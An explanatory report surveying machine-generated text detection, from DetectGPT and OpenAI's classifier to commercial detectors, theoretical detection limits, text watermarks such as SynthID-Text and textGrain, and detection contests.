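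In DetectGPT's fake news test, each generator continued real news articles from their first 30 tokens. On the output of GPT-NeoX, an open model with 20 billion parameters, DetectGPT reached an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.81 for the best earlier untrained method. Its advantage was much smaller on GPT-NeoX's continuations of Wikipedia paragraphs, where it scored 0.79 against 0.76 for the best alternative, and it did slightly worse than the alternative on the model's short stories.

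OpenAI's RoBERTa detectors from 2019 did about as well as DetectGPT on English news. On English news written by the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, the larger RoBERTa detector scored 0.92 and DetectGPT 0.84, even though OpenAI had trained its detector only on GPT-2's output. The RoBERTa detectors did worse on medical text and failed completely on German.

DetectGPT provides some of the best evidence that the generator itself matters. Mitchell and colleagues found that detection worked best, on average, when the generator scored its own text, as one would expect of a method that looks for peaks in a particular model's probabilities. When another model did the scoring, a larger model or one more similar to the generator was not always better. Mitchell and colleagues cite a larger study by Mireshghallah and colleagues (2023), which found that small models made the best substitutes when the generator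 was unknown.

The method is slow because it requires probabilities for the original text and all its rewrites, and some providers do not supply these probabilities. In 2023, they were available for GPT-3 but not for ChatGPT.

### Training generator and detector against each other

In all the work described so far, the detector was trained after the generator was finished, but the two can also be trained together. In *RADAR* (2023), Hu, Chen and Ho alternate between training a detector and training a second model that rephrases machine-written text. The rephrasing model is rewarded when the detector classifies its output as human-written, and the detector then trains on that output. *Style-News* (Wang, Chang and Peng, 2024) applies this idea to fake news. Its generator writes in the style of a given publisher, and two classifiers train against it, one to identify which publisher a text resembles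 and the other to label the text as human-written or machine-written.

This is close to the arms race that the Grover team had in mind, except that the detector's builder plays both sides. A detector hardened this way has been exposed only to the opponents used in training. In *Hitting a Moving Target*, Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026) ran three rounds of such a contest on the abstracts of scientific papers. Before each new round, they retrained the detector on all the machine text from earlier rounds. The attacker needed more attempts each time but still succeeded, and in the last round the detector caught only 49% of the newest machine text.

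### OpenAI's classifier of 2023

After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, teachers and editors wanted a detector for text from any source. OpenAI published one on 31 January 2023. It was a language model trained on pairs of human and machine texts about the same topic. The machine texts came from many models by OpenAI and other organisations. OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) reports that the detector correctly flagged 26% of the machine-written texts in a "challenge set" of English texts and wrongly flagged 9% of the human-written ones. It was very unreliable on texts under 1,000 characters, and could give wrong answers with extreme confidence when a text was unlike its training data.

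The figures are not comparable with the 95% for GPT-2, which came from long texts by a single known generator. Even so, if a tool flags machine text only about three times as often as human text, a flag is weak evidence against any particular author. OpenAI withdrew the classifier on 20 July 2023, citing its low accuracy. This counts somewhat against the claim that the generator's makers have the best detector, since OpenAI had the weights of its own models and could produce as many samples from them as it wanted, but still did not have a usable general detector.

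### Detection in 2025 and 2026

Other companies did better within two years. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested three commercial detectors (GPTZero, Originality.ai and Pangram) and an open-source detector based on RoBERTa. The two University of Chicago economists, who declared no conflicts of interest, used 1,992 passages in six genres, including news, novels and restaurant reviews. The machine text came from GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Pangram's error rates were close to zero, according to the university's summary of the study (BFI, 2025), while the open-source detector wrongly flagged up to 78% of human text. All three commercial detectors were less accurate on passages under 50 words, according to Chicago Booth.

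*Findings of the Counter Turing Test* (Roy, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition at a March 2025 workshop to separate New York Times articles from versions generated by six models, including GPT-4o. The winning team scored an F1 of 1.0000 with a group of fine-tuned DeBERTa models, which, like RoBERTa, read in both directions. The organisers scored entries on F1 rather than at a fixed false positive rate, and the training and test articles came from the same collection, which is the easiest condition for a trained detector. Even so, four of the eleven teams scored below 0.95.

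The same competition included a rough test of self-recognition. One baseline asked each of the six generators to rephrase a text and attributed the text to whichever model changed it least, on the theory that a model makes few changes to its own writing. Roy and colleagues report an F1 of 0.05 for this method, against 0.95 for the best trained classifier. With six equally common generators, naming the same one every time would also score about 0.05, so possibly one model made the fewest changes to every text.

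Pangram Labs, which sells the Pangram detector, claims much lower error rates than the academic tests could measure. *Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026), written by a team at the company, reports that the detector flags 0.0041% of human texts, or about one in 24,000, and misses 0.34% of machine text. If the verdicts come from a threshold on the same score used to calculate the AUROC, these error rates imply an AUROC of at least 0.996. The report gives 0.9916, so the figures probably come from different sets of texts.

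Independent evidence supports the claim about false positives fairly well. Epoch AI, a research group, tested the detectors available in June 2026 on 495 human passages of about 500 words each, all written before 2022. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none and Originality.ai flagged 19, mostly fiction. No errors in 495 is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6%, so larger tests are more informative:

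- *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) found one false positive among 5,000 scientific abstracts.
- *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) found two among 20,100 old web pages.
- Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, found none among 9,687 English documents, though one member of that team works at Pangram.

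Together these make three errors in about 34,800 texts, for slightly different versions of Pangram. That is roughly one in 12,000.

The share of machine text that detectors catch varies far more. Epoch AI tested three detectors on text from Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. When these models worked from short, ordinary prompts, no detector missed more than 2 of 297 passages. On another 297 passages, written in a way that made them harder to recognise, the detectors missed between 10% and 18%. When models rewrote scientific abstracts, Pangram labelled 27% of the rewritten abstracts in the social sciences and 45% in the health sciences as fully human. It caught 71% of machine text in languages other than English, twice as much as an open detector did.

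Detectors also do worse on text by generators they were not trained on. Ren and colleagues trained detectors on text by one model and tested them on text by another. Detectors almost always caught more than 89% of the text by the model they had trained on, but one trained on Meta's Llama 3.3 caught only 55% of the text by gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model. Transfer was better between models of the same family, such as Google's Gemini models, much as Bakhtin and colleagues had found in 2019. Commercial detectors train on many generators and still have this weakness. When OpenAI released GPT-5.4 on 5 March 2026, Pangram identified only 34% of the abstracts that Ren and colleagues had the model write. Pangram's own test at the time gave 99.5%. Ren and colleagues could not explain the gap but thought it might come from text length or their prompt. In May, however, Pangram acknowledged that it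 had recently been marking some text by the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models as human. It released an update, and Ren and colleagues found that detection improved greatly afterward.

Simple word-count classifiers like those of 2019 are less effective against newer models. *SnapJudge* (2026), a study of mathematical writing, tested similar classifiers on proofs by leading models. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the best simple classifier caught 31% of the proofs, while the study's detectors, built from larger neural networks, caught about 90%.

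### General-purpose models as detectors

By late 2026, users no longer needed a specialized detector to identify machine-written text. Desai and colleagues gave leading language models one text at a time and asked whether a person or a machine had written it, without providing examples or further training. On 36,427 documents from 24 public collections, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the fully machine-written texts and wrongly flagged one of the 9,687 human documents. Pangram 4.1, a specialized detector, also caught 97% and flagged no human documents. One of the researchers works at Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini, but models from OpenAI and Anthropic performed about as well.

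This ability is new. On a smaller sample, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, judged who wrote the prose with 55% accuracy, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 94%. Across 61 models, detection accuracy had a correlation of 0.94 with general ability. Some of the public test documents may have been in the models' training data, but accuracy was at most 3.4% lower on stories that appeared after training ended.

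There is little sign that these models are especially good at recognising their own writing. Desai and colleagues compared stories by GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, and both detectors gave higher scores to Sol's. Fable 5.2 correctly identified which company's model had written a text for 99.8% of texts by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models, so it recognised competitors' writing about as reliably as its own family's. However, it mistook nearly all texts by Kimi K3, a Chinese model, for Claude's. Desai and colleagues suspect that Kimi's developer trained it on Claude's output, which would have passed on Claude's style.

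### What access a detector builder needs

The generator's weights are less important for detection than Grover's results suggested. They help most when a detector works directly from the generator's probabilities, as DetectGPT does, but a provider can supply those probabilities without releasing the weights. An unrelated model trained on labelled examples can detect the generator's text as well as the generator itself or better, as RoBERTa did with GPT-2's output. Having the weights does let researchers produce samples under every sampling setting and retrain the generator as an attacker might.

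Most successful detectors have depended on large numbers of the generator's outputs, produced under varied conditions. Anyone can buy these outputs once the model is on sale, but its makers can produce them earlier, so they can have a detector ready on the day of release. Pangram's weeks of poor performance in the spring of 2026 suggest that this head start is somewhat useful, though samples from the original model help less in detecting versions that someone else has trained further.

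Two approaches need neither weights nor labelled outputs. One is to ask a capable general-purpose model whether a machine wrote the text, although the model's developer will have trained it on a lot of web text, some of it machine-written. The other comes from Ren and colleagues, who start with known human texts and an unsorted batch of new ones. They look for a classifier that labels all the known human texts as human, but as few of the new texts as possible. The classifier can then detect the machine texts by the features they share, even if the generator is unknown. In their tests, this method caught about as many machine texts as a detector trained on labelled output from the right generator. However, it cannot judge a single text in isolation, because the batch must contain enough other texts from the same source.

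Both this method and ordinary training also need human writing, which has become harder to get. In 2019 the Grover team expected defenders to be short of machine-written articles. Machine text is now easy to produce, but nobody can be sure that a person wrote a recent web page. Older writing is an imperfect substitute because people's style changes. When Ren and colleagues trained a detector on abstracts from 2010, it correctly recognised 86% of that year's human sentences but only 73% of those from 2020, when almost no abstracts were machine-written. The only remedy they know of is paying people to write.

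## Statistical limits of detection, and watermarks

A detector can work only if machine text differs measurably from human text. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) argued in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* that this difference will shrink as generators improve, until even the best possible detector is unreliable. Their argument relies on a theorem that holds for every detector and an assumption about generators that is much harder to check.

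### A ceiling for every detector

Treat human writing as a probability distribution H over all possible texts, and a generator's output as another distribution M. The total variation distance (TV) between them is the largest gap between the probabilities that M and H give to the same set of texts. It can be calculated as

TV = ½ × the sum, over all texts s, of |M(s) − H(s)|

TV is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if no text could come from both. The argument then runs as follows:

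1. A detector with a fixed threshold divides all texts into those it flags and those it passes. Its true positive rate (TPR) is the probability that M gives to the flagged set, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the probability that H gives to it.
2. By the definition of TV, these two probabilities differ by at most TV, so TPR ≤ FPR + TV.
3. AUROC is the area under the curve of TPR against FPR. The best curve that step 2 allows is a line that starts at TV and rises to 1. The area above that line is a triangle whose two equal sides are 1 − TV, so AUROC ≤ 1 − (1 − TV)²/2, which is the same as

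AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

4. Better generators imitate human writing more closely, so TV falls, and the ceiling on AUROC falls with it.

| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Highest possible TPR at a 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% |
| 0.2 | 0.680 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.89 | 0.994 | 90% |

The last column is more worrying for anyone who must avoid false accusations. To catch 90% of machine texts while flagging only 1% of human ones, a detector needs a TV of at least 0.89, which means the two distributions must barely overlap.

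### Whether generators approach human text

Steps 1 to 3 are a proof, but step 4 is an assumption, as Sadasivan and colleagues acknowledge, because nobody can measure the TV between real distributions of whole texts. There are far too many possible texts, and almost none ever appear in a sample.

The team supported this with two experiments. In one, small neural networks learned an artificial language of three-token sequences, for which the exact TV can be calculated, and the larger ones came closer to the original. In the other, the team sorted GPT-2's vocabulary into five groups, replaced every token with its group's label, and compared the label sequences in GPT-2's output with those in WebText. The distance was smaller for larger versions of GPT-2. This is weak evidence about real articles, because merging 50,000 tokens into five groups can only hide differences, and the true distance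 may be much larger than the measured one.

The inequality in step 2 also means that TV must be at least TPR − FPR, so a detector that performs well proves that the distance is large. Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of machine texts with almost no false positives, which implies a TV of about 0.97 or more for the documents in that test. Even on the passages that Epoch AI had made harder to recognise, the detectors caught at least 82%, which implies a TV of roughly 0.8. Some of that distance may come from differences in subject matter between the human and machine documents. But if generators are converging on human writing, their ordinary output was still far from it in 2026.

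One likely reason is that developers train chatbots to give helpful answers in a consistent manner, rather than to reproduce the distribution of human writing. A chatbot can get better at this without writing more like the general population. An attacker, however, might want to imitate human writing. Sadasivan and colleagues point out that H can stand for the writing of one person or group, and M for a model trained to mimic it. The assumption in step 4 is therefore more plausible for text from a determined attacker who can retrain a model than for a chatbot's default output.

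Developers also choose sampling methods that make text pleasant to read, which can increase its distance from human writing. Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues (2019), in *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled*, generated text with the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 using three sampling methods. They trained a separate BERT detector for each method and asked university students to judge some of the same kinds of text after ten practice examples. The figures below are for 192-token excerpts.

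| Sampling method | Accuracy of the BERT detector | Accuracy of the students |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k (k = 40) | 88% | 64% |
| Top-p (p = 0.96) | 81% | 77% |
| Full distribution | 79% | 71% |

Top-k text was the hardest for the students to identify and the easiest for the detector. People notice contradictions and strange word choices, many of which come from the tail of the distribution that top-k sampling removes. Top-k sampling also makes a generator overuse common words, which readers overlook but a classifier picks up. Under top-k sampling, 500 tokens accounted for up to 80% of the probability, compared with at least 1,100 tokens for the same share in human text. The students made only about 80 judgments of machine text per sampling method, so their figures are approximate, but the detector's advantage on top-k text is large. Ippolito and colleagues concluded that improvements in sampling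 had mostly served to fool people. Machine text that reads like human writing may therefore be very far from it in total variation distance.

Part of the detector's success with top-k text came from the test's design. When GPT-2 wrote without a prompt, the first token of a top-k text was always one of the same 40, and a detector could reach about 90% accuracy from two tokens. Accuracy fell to about 65% when GPT-2 started from one human-written word.

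Detection in the experiment was also more accurate on longer excerpts. For text generated without a starting word and sampled with top-p or from the full distribution, accuracy rose from about 55% for the shortest excerpts to 81% for the longest.

### Many texts from one source

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, built their reply to the impossibility argument on this effect. They accept the bound, but note that it applies to whatever the detector is given. If a detector receives n independent texts from one source, what matters is the distance between the distributions of whole sets of n texts. For large n this is roughly

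TV(Mⁿ, Hⁿ) ≈ 1 − exp(−n × C)

where C, the Chernoff information, is a measure of how far apart M and H are. Unless M and H are identical, C is greater than 0, so the distance approaches 1 as n grows and the ceiling on AUROC approaches 1 with it. The number of texts needed can grow as fast as 1/TV², so halving the distance may require four times as many.

Suppose some grammatical feature appears in 50% of human sentences and 60% of machine sentences. A detector that flags every sentence with the feature catches 60% of machine sentences but also flags 50% of human ones, so its verdict on a single sentence is nearly worthless. If the detector instead counts the feature in 500 independent sentences from one source, it will find about 250 instances for a human (standard deviation 11.2) and about 300 for a machine (standard deviation 11.0). A threshold of 275 is more than two standard deviations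 from both averages, so the detector misclassifies only about 1% of sources of each kind. With 100 sentences, the error rate would be around 16%.

Chakraborty and colleagues also tested the idea on real text. The AUROC of a simple word-count classifier rose from 0.73 to 0.97 when it received two texts from the same source instead of one. If the classifier's scores were normally distributed, a second independent text would raise the AUROC to only about 0.81, so something else in the set-up probably contributed. Their other results, in which the AUROC of ready-made detectors rose from around 0.5 to 0.9 as the passages got longer, are more believable.

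The main weakness of the reply is its assumption that sentences are independent. Sentences in one article share a topic and a style, so each new sentence adds less information than the last. Chakraborty and colleagues extended their theorem to dependent sentences and found that detection remains possible but requires more sentences. As an extreme case, suppose the 500 sentences came in blocks of ten, and either every sentence in a block had the feature or none did. The detector would then have only 50 independent observations, and its errors would be about 24% instead of 1%.

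Human writers also differ from one another. H describes people in general, but a suspect account belongs to one person, who may use the feature in 60% of sentences. More text from that person will make the detector more confident in the wrong answer. Similarly, if a detector is biased against people writing in a second language, running it on more of their posts will not remove the bias.

### Judging accounts instead of texts

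The reply is most useful where one source produces a lot of text. Chakraborty and colleagues give the example of a Twitter account that may be a bot, where a platform can collect many posts before deciding. A teacher with a single essay usually cannot collect more text.

The Middlebury team relied on the same idea in 2019 when it considered one or two flagged texts in a hundred enough reason to suspect a network. Suppose a detector flags 2% of a generator's texts and one in 10,000 human texts, and a platform investigates any account with at least three flags among its last 500 posts. A fully automated account would average ten flags and be investigated 99.7% of the time. An account run by a person would average 0.05 flags and reach three about once in 50,000 cases. A detector that misses 98% of machine texts can therefore find nearly all automated accounts if its false positive rate is very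 low.

These figures again assume that flags are independent. But false positives are likely to cluster on people with an unusual writing style, so the platform would investigate more innocent accounts than calculated. It would also miss accounts that mix a few machine-written posts with many human ones, and accounts with few posts so far. An investigation can at least use other evidence, such as when the accounts were opened and whether they post the same links.

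### Watermarks based on word lists

A provider can also raise the limit on detector performance by making its generator's text different from human text. Sadasivan and colleagues acknowledge that their bound may allow near-perfect detection of a watermarked generator, because the watermark makes TV large.

In the simplest text watermark, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues introduced in 2023, the difference is an excess of words from a secret list:

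1. Before each new token, the program combines a secret key with the previous token and uses the result to divide the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list. The division looks random to anyone without the key, and it changes with the previous token.
2. The program raises the scores of the green tokens and then samples as usual, so green tokens come up more often than they otherwise would.
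3. To check a text, a detector uses the key to reconstruct the lists at every position and counts the green tokens. It does not need the model.

If half of the vocabulary is green, a writer who does not know the key will use green words about half the time. For a text of n words, of which G are green, the detector calculates

z = (G − n/2) / √(n/4)

The z-score is the number of standard deviations by which the count of green words exceeds the expected count. In a text of 200 words, the detector expects 100 green words. If it finds 130, then z = 30 / √50, or about 4.2. Only about one unmarked text in 70,000 would have that many green words by chance. A 40-word comment with the same proportion would have 26 green words and a z of 1.9, which about 4% of unmarked comments would reach. Sadasivan and colleagues report that, on news articles, the scheme caught 99.8% of the machine text at a false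 positive rate of 1%.

Developers can calculate a watermark's false positive rate mathematically, but they have to estimate an ordinary detector's rate from a collection of human writing. The calculation assumes that human word choices are unrelated to the watermark's key. Quotations from watermarked text and phrases repeated many times can violate that assumption.

### SynthID and watermarks that leave the probabilities alone

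Favouring green words slightly changes what the generator writes. Other schemes avoid this by changing only the source of randomness. A language model already picks each token at random, and the program can generate the random numbers from a secret key and the preceding words. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) compares this to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of dice. The game is the same for the players, but someone who knows pi can later tell that the moves came from its digits. Scott Aaronson proposed this kind of watermark in 2022.

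The best-known example is SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2024 and Google uses in its Gemini models. It picks each token through a tournament. In the simplest version, it draws two candidates from the model's usual probabilities. It uses the key and the preceding words to assign each possible token a score of 0 or 1, and the candidate with the higher score wins, with ties broken at random. Averaged over all possible keys, either candidate is equally likely to win, so the model's probabilities stay the same. The full system uses more candidates and several rounds.

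A detector with the key looks up the score of each token in a text. In unmarked text, about half of the tokens score 1. In marked text, when the two candidates were different tokens, the winner scores 1 three times out of four. But if the model was certain of the next word, both candidates were the same token, which scores 1 only half the time, as in unmarked text. The watermark therefore exists only where the model had a choice. Anthropic gives the example of a sentence about Isaac Newton's *Principia*, where the next word has to be "Mathematica". Code and factual passages contain many words that are fixed in this way. A human text that a model has only proofread may contain too few of the model's words for the watermark to be detectable. A machine translation is watermarked throughout, because the model chose every word.

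Google DeepMind also checked whether users noticed any loss of quality. It watermarked the answers to some Gemini queries and found no statistically significant difference in thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings between watermarked and unwatermarked answers.

A clear positive result from a watermark detector shows only that a particular provider's model was probably involved. Anthropic says its watermark cannot distinguish text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited. Finding no watermark does not show that a person wrote the text, since another company's model would have used a different key or none.

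### Searching a record of past outputs

A provider can also keep a copy of the text instead of altering it. Krishna and colleagues (2023) proposed storing everything a model writes in a database. To check a passage, the provider searches for stored text with a similar meaning, so the wording need not be identical. This works even for predictable text, which has too few plausible wordings to carry a watermark.

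Sadasivan and colleagues point out that storing every output compromises privacy. They also found that a match does not show who wrote the text first. If a student asks a chatbot to rephrase an essay, the new version goes into the database, and a search for the student's original will find it. Large providers would also get more false matches because they store more texts. If the chance of a false match were one in a billion for each stored text, a search through a billion texts would wrongly match an unrelated human passage about 63% of the time.

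### What the provider has to do

| Method | The provider's part | What someone needs to check a text |
|---|---|---|
| Trained detector | None, though samples from the generator help | The detector |
| Watermark | Apply the mark whenever the model writes, and protect the key | The key, or access to the provider's detector |
| Output record | Store every output | Access to the provider's search |

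All these methods lose accuracy when someone rewrites the text. In tests by Sadasivan and colleagues, rewriting reduced the share of machine text detected at a 1% false positive rate from 100% to 60% for OpenAI's RoBERTa detector and from 99.3% to 9.7% for a word-list watermark. It also reduced the accuracy of a record search from 100% to below 60%.

Watermarks can also be forged. An attacker might try to embarrass a provider by passing off offensive human-written text as the work of its model. In another test, Sadasivan and colleagues forged the word-list watermark well enough to reduce its AUROC from 0.998 to 0.013. Puccetti's *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (2026), a study for the European Commission, describes a trade-off between resisting removal and resisting forgery. A mark that survives heavy editing also survives edits that change the meaning,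 so an attacker can rewrite a marked text and still have it attributed to the provider. A digital signature cannot be forged, but it is easy to remove from a text. Puccetti compared five families of methods, including watermarks, metadata, logging and ordinary detectors, and found none that met all the requirements of European law.

Someone who runs their own copy of a model can avoid both watermarks and output records. The program that picks the tokens adds the watermarks described above, and anyone who has the weights can use a different program. A provider's records contain only outputs that passed through its own servers. Sadasivan and colleagues concluded that watermarks can prevent misuse only if every major generator has one, since an attacker could otherwise switch to a generator without one.

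A company that keeps a dangerous generator's weights private can detect its text with watermarks, records of its output and a trained detector. If it publishes the weights along with the detector, it can rely only on the detector for text that other people generate. The Grover team was in this position with anyone who received its largest model.

### Watermarks in use by late 2026

For several years, Google was the main company to watermark text on a large scale. Others followed in 2026, mostly because the European Union has required providers to mark machine-generated content since 2 August. Anthropic announced on 14 August that future Claude models would use a version of SynthID-Text. The company applied the watermark worldwide because it had no lasting way to limit it to one region, and promised a detection service for outside developers.

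OpenAI announced its own watermark, textGrain, on 5 October. According to *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026), the company planned to mark eligible text from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in the European Union over the following weeks. Business customers elsewhere could switch the watermark on. At a target false positive rate of 1%, OpenAI's detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and about 95% of 400-token ones. Detection rates were substantially lower for mathematics. Changing a quarter of the words reduced detection to 17%.

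textGrain is designed to control how much a watermark reduces the variety of a model's answers. If the key and the preceding words completely determine the next word, a model will tend to give the same answer each time it receives the same question. In *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*, a China Science Daily article by Fan Xiaoli (2026), Li Xiang, the first author of OpenAI's technical paper, explained the alternative. Suppose a model is equally likely to call the weather warm or cold. Half of the possible keys could raise the chance of "warm" to 70%, and the other half could lower it to 30%. Averaged over the keys, the chance is still 50%, and under any one key the model can still vary its answer somewhat. A larger change in the probabilities is easier to detect but leaves less variety, so textGrain limits how much variety the watermark may remove.

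Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca*, published on 2 December, describes another solution. The system holds several sets of keys and picks one at random for each request, so repeated questions get different answers. In its own tests on 256-token outputs, Mistral detected between 91% and 95% of the marked texts at a target false positive rate of 0.1%, which was better than SynthID-Text and textGrain did with a similar loss of variety. A proof checker has verified the mathematical guarantees. But Mistral also publishes the weights of some of its models, and people who run those models themselves can leave out the watermark, because it is applied during sampling.

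These detection rates are no better than those of the best ordinary detectors on unedited text, although the tests used different texts. Unlike those detectors, a watermark identifies the provider and has a false positive rate that does not depend on how people write. It should also keep working if generators eventually write like people. It offers little for short posts, and the European code of practice on marking exempts texts under 200 tokens, according to the United Nations University.

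Google opened its SynthID detector to the general public in October, according to ICTjournal's *Google et OpenAI renforcent le marquage des contenus générés par IA* (2026). But OpenAI limited its text detector to approved researchers and expert organisations, citing the risk of missed watermarks and false positives. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* calls text watermarking and detection "early technologies with significant limitations".

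Because every provider has its own key, anyone checking whether a machine wrote a text has to consult several detectors. Puccetti proposes a central service that would pass each text to all participating providers. Such a service would need much stricter thresholds than a single detector. If 20 providers each had a false positive rate of 1%, and their errors were independent, the service would wrongly flag about 18% of human texts. At Mistral's target of 0.1% per provider, it would wrongly flag about 2%.

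## Measuring whether generating or detecting is harder

When OpenAI published its classifier in January 2023, it wrote that it was unclear whether detection has an advantage in the long term. The answer depends on what one measures. There are at least four candidates:

- the money and computing power that each side spends
- the size of detector needed to reach a given accuracy against a given generator
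- the number of texts by a new generator that a detector needs as examples before it works well
- the delay between a new generator's release and the detector's recovery

These measures can disagree. A generator may cost thousands of times more to build than its detector and still cost less to use.

### What each side pays

Zellers and colleagues spent $25,000 training the largest version of Grover and about $10,000 on cloud computing to collect its training data. In The Gradient, Zellers argued that $35,000 was so little that a serious adversary would probably ignore the published weights and train a larger model.

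Turning Grover into a detector cost almost nothing compared with training the generator. The detector trained on 100,000 articles, counting repeats, while the generator trained on about 410 million passages. At the same price per passage, the detector's extra training would cost about $6. This excludes the cost of generating the examples and, more importantly, the $35,000 for the model the detector starts from.

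The balance changes once both models are in use, because an adversary runs its generator only for its own articles, while a platform has to run its detector on everyone's. Reading a text takes a model about as many calculations as writing one of the same length. If the two models are the same size and 1% of articles are machine-generated, the platform does about 100 times as much computing as the adversary.

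Even so, the platform's computing bill is small. Reading a passage takes about a third of the calculations needed to train on it, so at 2019 prices the largest Grover could check a million articles for about $20. This estimate optimistically assumes the chips are always busy, but even at ten times the price, a platform could check 170 million articles for what Grover cost to build.

Human reviewers are much more expensive. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 5% of a million human-written articles, and a reviewer paid $20 an hour spends two minutes on each flagged article. Reviewing those 50,000 articles costs about $33,000, nearly as much as building Grover. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, the cost falls to about $670.

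By 2026, neither adversaries nor detector builders had to train a large model. Adversaries could download one or buy text from a provider, and detector builders could start from someone else's model. *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (Condrey, 2026) describes experiments for a contest to recognise machine-written solutions to problems. The experiments cost about $48, plus an unrecorded amount for using Anthropic's Claude models. The resulting system used two Claude models to classify each solution separately, and a small trained classifier when they disagreed. It came first among nine teams, with an F1 of 0.85.

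A system like this is cheap to build but expensive to run on every article. Suppose a provider charges $10 per million tokens written and $2 per million tokens read, and articles are 1,000 tokens long. An adversary then pays $100 to generate 10,000 articles. If a platform receives a million articles, including those 10,000, it pays $2,000 to run one model on all of them. A small specialised detector would cost far less.

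Comparing costs does not show how much each side achieves with its spending. A large platform can easily spend twenty times as much as most adversaries, and a one-cent article is poor value if nobody believes it.

### How large a detector has to be

Grover's results suggested that a detector has to be about as large as the generator, because accuracy fell when the detector was smaller. Later results do not support this as a general rule. *Team DACTYL at PAN 2026* (Thorat, 2026) reports that a detector with only 4 million parameters reached an AUROC of 0.967 on RAID, a public benchmark that includes text from models with tens of billions of parameters.

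Thorat considers such scores misleading. The human and machine texts in a collection can differ in accidental ways, and a small detector can learn those differences instead of anything general about machine writing. Thorat trained a version of the tiny detector on each of five collections and tested each version on all five. Each version had an AUROC of at least 0.94 on the collection it was trained on, but often a much lower one on the others. For example, the version trained on DetectRL scored 0.98 there and 0.64 on MAGA-Bench.

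Size is also a poor predictor of accuracy among larger detectors. Thorat trained two detectors of broadly similar size on the same texts, and in the 2026 PAN contest, described below, DeBERTa-V3-large scored 0.88 and ModernBERT-large scored 0.96. The smallest adequate detector therefore depends on the architecture, the training texts and how closely the test texts resemble them, so the ratio of detector size to generator size means little on its own.

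### How many examples it needs, and how long it takes

The Grover team's detector needed thousands of the adversary's articles to reach its full accuracy, but sometimes a detector needs no examples of the new generator. For a 2025 contest, described in *Overview of the “Voight-Kampff” Generative AI Authorship Verification Task*, Bevendorff, Wang and colleagues (2025) kept all text by two OpenAI models, o1 and o1-mini, out of the training data. They had previously found that o1 was much harder to detect for detectors trained on other models. This time the detectors, including a simple word-counting program identical to one from the earlier study, had little trouble with it. The organisers could not explain the change, but suggested that the training data may have included text by a similar model, or that 300 test texts were too few.

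A change of topic can affect a detector as much as a change of generator. In the contest that Condrey won, all the training examples were about mathematics, but 84% of the test examples were about other topics, mostly business. Condrey's first classifier had an F1 of 0.97 on held-out mathematics and 0.69 on the test. The number of examples also doesn't measure how hard they are to get, which depends on whether the adversary's model is for sale.

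The delay before recovery is easier to interpret, because people are exposed to undetected text during that time. Pangram's detector took about two months or more to recover after GPT-5.4's release. If a generator that defeats the detector appears every six months, and each recovery takes two months, the detector is weak a third of the time.

The harm this does depends on how many people use the new generator in those months and what they use it for. A detector can also seem to recover quickly if its makers lower the threshold, which catches more machine text but also wrongly flags more human text. A recovery time is meaningful only if the false positive rate has stayed the same.

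### Contests between generators and detectors

In most studies the same researchers produce the machine text and build the detector, so they decide how hard the test will be. Contests in which separate teams do the generating and the detecting avoid this problem.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began a pilot study of text generators and detectors in April 2024. Iyer, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *2024 NIST GenAI (Pilot Study)*, report that 172 organisations or individuals registered, but only six generator teams and 11 detector teams took part. Each generator received a topic and about 25 news articles, and had to summarise them in at most 250 words. Four people also wrote summaries of each topic. The detectors received only the summaries, and scored each from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to be machine-made.

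NIST used AUROC and the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a detector's score and the truth (1 for machine, 0 for human). Lower is better, and a detector that always outputs 0.5 gets 0.25. Unlike AUROC, the Brier score penalises a detector that ranks texts correctly but gives them all scores near 0.

The first round used summaries by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the detectors' AUROC ranged from about 0.4 to 1. GPT-4 was not significantly harder to detect than GPT-3.5. The best detector scored 1.000 on GPT-4 and 0.996 on GPT-3.5, though the two models produced only 64 summaries in total. Later rounds added summaries by the outside teams. In the third, one detector scored at least 0.9969 against 26 of the roughly 50 generator entries. Some generators, however, produced summaries that most of the detectors missed.

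Detector scores rose over the three rounds, and Iyer and colleagues conclude that detectors generally improved. But the test summaries changed each round, and the number of outside detector teams fell from 11 to eight and then six. If the weaker teams left, scores would have risen without anyone building a better detector. Teams could also enter many versions, and one entered 92 in the last round, so the best of a team's scores could be partly luck.

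A generator can beat a detector without producing text that is indistinguishable from human writing. NIST counted an AUROC of 0.5 or less as a success for the generator, and the lowest AUROC in the third round was 0.0083. Reversing that detector's scores would have given an AUROC of 0.99, so they separated the two kinds of text almost perfectly but in the wrong direction.

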